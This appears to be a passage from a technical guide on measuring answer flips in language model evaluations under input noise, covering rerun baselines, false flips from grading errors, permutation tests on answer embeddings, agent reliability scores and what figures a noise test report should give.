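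Even that excess is uncertain. Its standard error is about 1.8 points if the two flip rates are independent, so the true excess could be zero. It could also represent a larger effect than it seems to. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that, for a result with two possible values,

expected flip rate = average of the two rerun baselines + average squared change in the success rate

The two baselines are for clean and noisy inputs. Small changes in a question's success rate barely affect the excess because they are squared. An excess of 2 points could come from 10 questions whose results switch completely, or from 250 whose success rates each move by 20 points, since 10 × 1² and 250 × 0.2² both equal 10.

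The noisy inputs need reruns as well. Suppose noise raises the success rate on a question from 70% to 90%. Two clean runs disagree 42% of the time, but a clean and a noisy run disagree only 34% of the time. If the clean reruns were the only baseline, adding noise would appear to make the model more consistent than rerunning the same clean input. Two noisy runs disagree 18% of the time, so the average of the two baselines is 30%. The clean-noisy disagreement rate is 4 points higher than this average, which is the square of the change in success rate (0.2² = 0.04).

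### False flips from grading errors

A wrong verdict on one of two answers can create a false flip. At an independent error rate e, exactly one verdict is wrong on a share

2e(1 − e)

of the questions. For the model grader that Gao and colleagues used, the error rate was 4.25%, which would produce false flips on about 8% of questions. String matching can be much worse. On 200 HotpotQA answers, it rejected 36 that were correct, for example because the model wrote "three" instead of "3". Independent errors at that rate of 18% would produce false flips on about 30% of questions.

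Real grading errors are less independent than this. A grader that rejects "three" will probably reject it in both runs, which causes no flip. But if the model changes its wording, answering "3" on the clean input and "three" on the noisy one, the noise will seem to have made a correct answer wrong.

If the researcher grades every rerun separately, the rerun baseline already includes the false flips caused by grading errors, and subtracting them again would count them twice. In the worked example, grading errors alone could explain the whole 8% baseline, and the model might be perfectly stable between runs. Reading the 50 flipped pairs would show how many are genuine and take far less time than checking all 1,000 answers. This would miss cases where a grading error hid a real flip, so a random sample of the unchanged pairs is worth reading too. Grading identical answers only once also removes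 some false flips.

### Testing the whole spread of answers

Right-or-wrong scores can't show whether noise has changed what a model tends to say. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a test for this that needs no answer key. For one question, it works as follows:

1. Collect k answers to the clean input and k to the noisy one.
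2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute how similar pairs of answers are.
3. Measure the distance between two sets of similarities: those among the clean answers, and those between clean and noisy answers.
4. Pool all 2k answers, deal them at random into two groups of k, and compute the distance again. Repeat this B times.
5. Count the shuffles whose distance is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (count + 1) / (B + 1).

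If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the real distance, the p-value is 13 / 1,000, or 0.013. Shuffling takes little compute because it reuses the answers already collected. It is valid because the labels "clean" and "noisy" would be interchangeable if the noise had no effect.

The distance is hard to interpret without its p-value, because it is rarely zero. When Rauba and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer a health question as a doctor, nurse or other medical worker, the distances were 0.20 to 0.25, but none was statistically significant, so they were not evidence of a real change. Telling it to answer as a comedian gave a distance of 0.32, which was significant.

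The test can miss a change in the answers when a question has only two possible answers. Suppose a model says "yes" half the time on the clean input and 90% of the time on the noisy one. Two clean answers match half the time, and so do a clean and a noisy answer (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). Because the two sets of similarities look the same, the test will probably miss the change. Including the similarities among the noisy answers, which match 82% of the time, would fix this. The distance that Wu and colleagues use in C3 includes them, and the same shuffling procedure would work with it.

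Two long reports may have nearly identical embeddings even when they differ in one crucial number. Rauba and colleagues found that changes were harder to detect with longer inputs, which matters here because long documents are the main interest.

Testing each of 500 questions separately requires strong evidence for each one. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 5%, the simplest correction divides 0.05 by 500, which gives a threshold of 0.0001. Reaching that threshold takes at least 9,999 shuffles. With 20 answers per condition, scored as right or wrong, a model that always answered a question correctly on the clean input would have to get 8 or fewer of 20 right on the noisy input to meet the threshold. This test can identify a few badly affected questions, but it will miss many smaller changes.

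### What to report

Published results seldom include enough detail to judge whether a model's answers stay consistent. Zhang, Huang and colleagues examined the main results tables for four recent models: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1. They looked for seven families of long-input benchmarks, including needle tests, and found none in any of the tables, which mostly covered coding and agent tasks. They did not examine models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. DeepSeek did report a long-input score of 51.5% for the base version of its model in another table, but such scores are averages and would not show whether individual answers changed when noise was added. The report on AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base goes further than those four tables by comparing accuracy with and without irrelevant documents.

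Research on AI agents comes closer to a full account. For *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The consistency score in the conference version, which corrects a mistake in an earlier preprint, is the average over tasks of

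(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 for an agent that always succeeds but also for one that always fails, so a weak agent can still look stable. Five runs also leave a noise floor, since an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

Their robustness score is less useful for finding flips. It divides accuracy under altered conditions by normal accuracy and caps the result at 1. In the worked example, the score would be 58 / 60, or 0.97. An agent that lost 30 tasks and gained 30 others would score 1. The repeated runs could supply the missing information if their results were published task by task. Rabanser and colleagues recommend both repeated runs and altered conditions as standard practice.

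A report on a noise test should give at least these figures, shown here with the worked example's numbers where it has them:

- **Accuracy in both conditions:** 60% clean and 58% noisy.
- **Flips in each direction:** 30 from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, out of 500.
- **Results that never changed:** 270 right both times and 180 wrong both times. With several noise samples, these are the questions that were right or wrong in every version, along with the number of versions.
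- **Rerun baseline:** 8% of results flipped between clean runs, with the matching figure for noisy runs and the model settings.
- **Worst-affected questions:** the average fall in success rate among the worst tenth, corrected for the noise floor.
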